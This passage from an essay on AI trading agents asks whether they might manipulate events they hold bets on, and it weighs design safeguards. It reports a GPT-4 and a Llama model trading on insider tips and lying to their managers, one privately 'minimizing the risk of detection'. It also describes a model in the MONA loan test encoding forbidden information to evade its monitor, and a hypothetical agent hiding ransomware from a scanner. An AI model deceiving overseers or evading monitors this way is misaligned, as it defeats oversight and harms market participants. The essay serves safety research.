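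Orders can also change an official number that settles a different contract. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated a market whose trades determined a benchmark, a published figure used to calculate payments on other contracts. Some of the manipulators used strategies produced by reinforcement learning. Manipulators did worse on their trades in the market but gained significantly more from their stake in the benchmark. Anyone with the opposite stake would lose. The suspected manipulators of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract had the same kind of incentive.

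In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the means of manipulation and a quick response. Posting online can provide both, so an agent could plausibly discover that route by trial and error too. Closing a factory or arranging a default provides neither, so an agent would probably have to find those routes by planning or recall.

### Language models under pressure to make money

A language model can recall a profitable form of misconduct without any training on profit. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at the safety organization Apollo Research gave GPT-4 the role of a stock trader at a struggling fictional firm, along with a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

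*When Agents Collude* (2026) describes a similar test with a version of Llama 3.1 much smaller than GPT-4. In one transcript, the model recommended in its private reasoning buying the shares before the news came out while "minimizing the risk of detection". It decided to tell its manager that it had found the opportunity through further analysis. When the manager asked whether it had known about the announcement, it said it had just been lucky.

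One transcript shows that this can happen but not how often. The model did not have to discover the opportunity, because the test included the tip. Insider trading also exploits an event without changing it. In neither test was the model given a way to make the merger happen or asked to find one.

The cover-up is more relevant to outside routes, because most of them also depend on hiding the link between the trade and the act. The Llama model worked out what to omit from its report without having practiced deceiving that manager. A trading model that knows about short-and-distort campaigns could similarly publish an attack on a company without mentioning its own short position.

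An agent that can describe a scheme won't necessarily use it. Many developers train their models to refuse to help with fraud, and training text that covers the Hovnanian case also covers the lawsuit that followed. Training on profit could weaken this restraint, as optimizing for sales did for El and Zou's models. But those models were trained on the reactions of a simulated audience, and the insider-trading tests relied on pressure from a prompt, so neither tested the effect of training on trading profit. To settle the question, an experiment would need to train a language model on trading profit, give it a position and a general set of tools, and leave it to discover that it could change the outcome.

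### How far trading firms let AI act alone

A system can use an outside route only if somebody has given it the means. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that sets voluntary standards, reports in *AI in Trading* (2026) that the AI in today's trading systems is not fully autonomous. Firms mostly use it in small parts of larger systems, to forecast prices and trading volumes or to suggest where to send an order. Human traders can intervene, and FMSB found no sign that firms were using generative AI directly in trading.

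Firms also set fixed limits on these systems, such as maximum order and position sizes. A position limit restricts how much a system can gain from any event. But these controls check orders, so they would not detect an email or a social media post.

The review draws on conversations with the board's members, who have reasons to describe their controls favorably. Breeden gave a similar account in June 2026 and warned that the situation could change quickly, but she cited the same review, so her speech does not independently confirm it. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, says that some firms had begun using AI in portfolio management and algorithmic trading but that adoption was uneven.

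*FILS US 2026* (Barnes, 2026), a trade-press preview of a Boston industry conference, reports that firms were experimenting with AI but used little of it live in their main investment and trading work. One participant said of his own firm, "The honest answer is not yet." Barnes also warns that public panels may show only the more conservative end of what firms are building.

Individual investors may be adopting trading agents faster than institutions. Wang and Saxena cite a report from the brokerage Robinhood that its customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026. Most of these accounts are probably too small to justify an elaborate scheme, but the $119 temperature bet in Paris shows that a cheap act can pay well on a small stake. A customer might also connect the same agent to a personal email or social media account, where no trading firm's compliance department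 would see what the agent wrote.

There appears to be no public record of an AI trading system causing an outside event to profit from its position. This is only weak evidence that such systems would not do so, because few of them have had both a large stake and the tools to act on it. A case would also be hard to identify. An investigator might trace a false rumor to a trading firm's account and still not know whether an employee or a program had decided to post it.

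## Can a trading agent be built without the incentive?

A trading agent has an incentive to influence an event only if it has both a stake in the event and a way to affect it outside the market, so a designer can remove the incentive by removing either one. A designer can also leave both in place and change the training so that the agent gets no extra reward for influencing the event.

### Removing the route

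The simplest design lets the agent place orders but not post, send messages or browse the web. Its decisions then cannot affect a factory fire or a thermometer, so a causal influence diagram would show no incentive to control them, however large the agent's position. This protection does not depend on training, since even an agent that has learned to seek profit by any available means would have no way to publish a rumor.

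This design takes nothing away from a network that reads only prices. A language model that researches companies loses more, but the firm can send it copies of news articles and company filings. Live browsing is riskier because every web request also sends information out, and the model could post text on any page with a comment box. Hall suggested an even more cautious arrangement, in which firms use neural networks to find trading signals and then trade on them with simpler, more predictable programs.

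An agent that can only place orders can still influence events that depend on prices, such as a weak company's default. It may also influence people through its explanations. If it writes a daily note about its trades and an employee forwards the note to clients, the agent has a way to publish.

Confinement also has to work as intended. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported that its models had reached real systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly offline simulation to the internet. Confinement is harder when a firm gives an agent general computer access and then blocks particular actions because, as *MONA* points out, there are usually many ways to achieve the same result. It is safer to start with no tools and add them one at a time.

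### Reducing the stake

Position limits reduce what an agent can gain from influencing an event. In the earlier example, where an act added $2 to a share's value, a limit of 100,000 shares would reduce the act's worth from $1 million to $190,000.

Under the limit, an honest trader who correctly judged that the share was $2 too cheap would also make $190,000 instead of $1 million. But an honest firm with ten good ideas can take ten small positions, while a saboteur would need to arrange ten separate fires. Position limits are therefore better at discouraging acts that take a lot of money or effort than easy ones such as posting rumors, which an agent can repeat for every company it trades.

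The limit should apply to the possible gain rather than the amount paid. At the odds of the $119 temperature bet in Paris, a $200 cap on the amount paid would still have allowed a profit of about $36,000. The limit should also cover all of a firm's systems and any related assets. Otherwise an agent that has reached its limit on a company's shares could buy put options, or short a fund that holds the shares.

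A firm can also bar its agent from betting on events that the agent or the firm could affect, much as Kalshi bars traders with influence over an event. Such a ban covers fairly few bets for a baseball player, but it could cover almost every listed company for an agent that can email anyone and post anywhere. The ban is therefore easiest to apply to agents with few tools, which also need it least because they can affect fewer events.

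Another option is to separate forecasting from trading. One system estimates the chance that a bank will fail, another program trades on the estimate, and the firm trains the forecaster on accuracy instead of profit. The forecaster's reward then doesn't depend on the trading position, but it still depends on whether the forecast comes true. The firm can also accidentally restore the profit incentive by keeping whichever forecasters made the most money.

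### Short horizons and approval

Suppose an agent shorts a company on Monday, posts a misleading warning about it on Tuesday, and buys the shares back on Wednesday. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the earlier actions some of the credit for Wednesday's profit. If the trading firm instead rewards each action only for its effect in the next minute, the agent gets no reward for the post unless the price moves that quickly.

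The agent also couldn't learn to buy a cheap share and wait a month. A short horizon wouldn't stop a rumor that works within a minute, like the posts in Byrd's experiment. If managers compare agents on quarterly profit, they may still select the ones that spread slow rumors.

*MONA*, which stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", tries to restore useful planning. An overseer estimates how much each action will help later, without seeing how it turns out. Training then uses

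Reward for an action = its immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of its future value

The agent's reward for Tuesday's post does not include Wednesday's profit. The agent is rewarded for the post's delayed effects only if the overseer thinks the post is a good idea.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the method on a language model that handled invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

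Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never objected. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

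This is a warning for any firm that plans to train an agent against a filter for misleading posts. In a similar hypothetical example from the paper, an agent trained to make money with a computer starts sending ransomware. If ordinary training penalizes the agent whenever a scanner finds malicious code, the agent may learn to compress the code so the scanner misses it. MONA would not reward the compression, because the overseer would see no benefit in it.

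The protection depends on keeping real results out of the overseer's estimate. In another version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten applications. The model soon learned to pass the nationality to the copy. A trading firm would make a similar mistake if it approved the kinds of action that were profitable last quarter. A prediction market could also fail as a judge of the agent's plans, since traders might foresee the profit from a hidden scheme and bid up the plan's price without explaining why.

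MONA's main drawback is that the agent does not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize as good. That could be expensive in trading, where a pattern every expert recognizes is probably already reflected in the price. The MONA paper proves that if approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the trained agent will do at least as well as the expert. But in January 2025 the MONA team advised against using the method on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

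MONA also does not prevent schemes that need only one step, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. It does not make the overseer honest either, so a manager who thought like Andrew Left might approve the Nvidia post.

### Leaving out the gains from influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) keeps the long horizon but changes how training calculates the reward. The designer first marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm on purpose. One of the paper's examples is an asset's market price, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal. Training then calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed without the agent's interference.

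In their simplest test, an agent can earn 10 points by taking a short path to an ice cream or 1 point by taking a longer path, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The modified agent takes the long path, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still in the way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the modified agent takes the short path. A trading agent built this way could still profit from a factory fire it did not cause.

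For example, suppose a contract pays $1 if a bank suffers a run, and an agent buys 100,000 contracts at 30 cents each. The real chance of a run is 40%, but the agent could raise it to 70% by posting a false rumor. Its average reward would be:

| | Agent does not post | Agent posts the rumor |
|---|---|---|
| Paid on what happens | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Paid on the chance without its interference | $10,000 | $10,000 |

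The second method still rewards the agent for noticing that the contract is too cheap, but it makes the rumor worthless.

The firm never observes the 40% chance. It sees only whether the run happened, and if the agent posted the rumor, the firm cannot see what would have happened otherwise. It could estimate the chance from the contract's price before the agent bought, but that would give 30% and would not reward the agent for a better forecast.

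The firm could instead use a separate model of the bank's finances. If the model's estimate is 45%, the agent receives $5,000 too much whether or not it posts. A mistaken estimate therefore doesn't bring back the incentive to spread rumors, as long as the agent cannot affect the estimate. But the agent will learn to buy whatever the model overrates, so the firm gains little from any insight the agent has and the model lacks.

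Updating the model with later news would make it more accurate, but some of that news might be a reaction to the rumor. If the estimate rose from 45% to 60% as a result, posting the rumor would earn the agent an extra $15,000. To remove the rumor's effect from the news, the firm would have to know the size of that effect, which it cannot observe.

Farquhar and colleagues explain that when effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone cannot separate the gains that pass through the delicate part of the world from the rest. For example, buying shares changes the agent's later profit directly, but it may also change what other investors believe, which affects the same profit. Separating the two effects requires a good simulator or extra assumptions.

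Backtesting is a cruder way to leave influence out of the reward, and it doesn't require such an estimate. But old records may not resemble the current market, and an agent trained on them may still try to influence events outside the market once it has a way to do so.

An agent that gains nothing from causing a bank run also gains nothing from avoiding one, so it might publish an accurate but alarming analysis and cause a run as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar side effect when they applied their method to Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. The recommender lost little accuracy and readers' interests changed more slowly, but they still changed, because showing people articles altered their interests even when the recommender had no incentive to alter them.

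### Changing the payment rule

*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) looks for ways to pay forecasters who can also affect the outcome. The paper calls a payment scheme *principal-aligned* if it never rewards forecasters for actions that harm the person or organization paying for the forecasts (the principal).

Suppose a company pays an employee $1,000 for a perfect forecast of whether a project will finish on time, and less as the squared error grows. An employee who honestly forecasts a 10% chance receives $190 if the project is on time and $990 if it is late, so the employee gains $800 from a delay. The company can fix this by adding a $1,000 bonus whenever the project is on time. The employee then receives $1,190 if the project is on time and $990 if it is late. An honest forecast still earns the most on average, because the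 bonus does not depend on the forecast.

This becomes expensive when many people can cause a delay. In an ordinary market with an automated market maker, each forecaster is paid only for improving on the previous forecast, so the maximum total payment does not grow with the number of forecasters. But each potential saboteur needs a separate bonus. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of any principal-aligned scheme relative to an ordinary one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

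For an AI system, the bonus need not cost money, because a training reward is only a number. Suppose an agent can short at most 100,000 shares of a company, and that position would gain $2 million if the company's factory burned down. The trading firm could subtract $2 million from the agent's reward after any fire at the factory, whether or not the agent was short. Starting a fire would then no longer increase the agent's reward, and its best trades would stay the same if it cannot affect fires.

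This approach needs a position limit, since an agent that was short a million shares would still make a net profit of $18 million. It also needs a list of harmful events and a reliable way to observe them. A false belief spreading among investors is much harder to measure than a fire. If the penalty depends on the official record, the agent gains by keeping the fire out of that record.

A bonus can also distort a forecast that affects the event it predicts. If a confident forecast encourages the team, an employee who gets a bonus for the team's success has a reason to sound too confident. Removing the bonus does not solve the problem, because *proper scoring rules*, the usual methods of rewarding honest forecasts, assume that forecasters cannot influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy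 stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper.

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule could make forecasts accurate even when they change the outcome. For a question with two possible outcomes, a suitable rule can make the error as small as the designer likes if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, which they compare to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

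A scoring rule can also reward an accurate forecast of a 10% chance of a bank run more than an accurate forecast of a 60% chance. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to the model, such as a subpoena to check whether a bank misreported a figure, and constructs a simple class of scoring rules that deters manipulation.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses competition instead. Suppose a bank's board must choose between two rescue plans, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. The board asks a forecaster about both and will score only the forecast for the plan it chooses. The worse plan's outcome is easier to predict, so the forecaster can expect a higher score by claiming that the better plan has only a 20% chance, which would lead the board to choose the worse one.

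Hudson proposes asking two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. Steering the board to the easier question then raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. If one lies about the chosen plan, the other can gain by telling the truth. Hudson proves that when both know the true probabilities and the board believes the more favorable forecast for each plan, the board chooses the best plan in every equilibrium. In a small simulation with eight possible actions, this kind of training prevented steering and also reduced it in models that had already learned it. The simulated forecasters sometimes disagreed, but the proof does not cover forecasters with different information.

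That gap matters when a system can influence the event outside the market. Suppose two systems forecast a 5% chance of a record temperature, and one secretly heats the thermometer and changes its forecast to 100%. It then beats its rival by a wide margin, so competition rewards the tampering. Event contracts can reward tampering in the same way.

### Teaching the agent the rules

Hall proposed training trading agents to follow the regulator's rule book. He based the idea on Anthropic's 2022 work in which a language model judges its own answers against a written set of principles, called a "constitution", and learns from those judgments. Regulators or exchanges could require trading firms to train their agents in a similar way on the regulator's or exchange's rules. Hall was unsure a new requirement was necessary, because managers are already responsible for what their algorithms do. He expected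 each firm to adapt the training to its own models, correct any misunderstandings it found, and keep repeating the rules so the agent did not forget them.

This could remove an agent's tendency to influence events outside markets, even when doing so would be profitable. It would suit language models better than networks that take only prices as input, because such networks have no concept of a misleading statement. The cost is the lost profit from every trade that is forbidden or that the agent wrongly believes is forbidden.

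An agent that followed every rule could still do harm, because the law does not clearly forbid every way of causing an event and profiting from it. The judge in the Hovnanian case, for example, never decided whether the planned default was manipulation. A firm could add a broader rule against trying to change any event in which the agent has a stake. But the rule would need exceptions for honest research, since a short seller who exposes a fraud is also trying to change what investors believe.

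Hall also said that firms must test whether an agent values compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught". The two can look identical during training if the agent loses reward only for detected violations. Byrd's spoofing recognizer, for example, could discourage only the behavior it detected. MONA's loan test is a more direct example of the danger, because the model learned to avoid the monitor's penalties while still using the forbidden information.

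One possible test is to give an agent two identical chances to profit by breaking a rule, one when a compliance officer appears to be reading its messages and one when no officer does. If the agent breaks the rule only when nobody seems to be watching, it has learned to avoid detection. If it follows the rule both times, it may value compliance, or it may have recognized the test.
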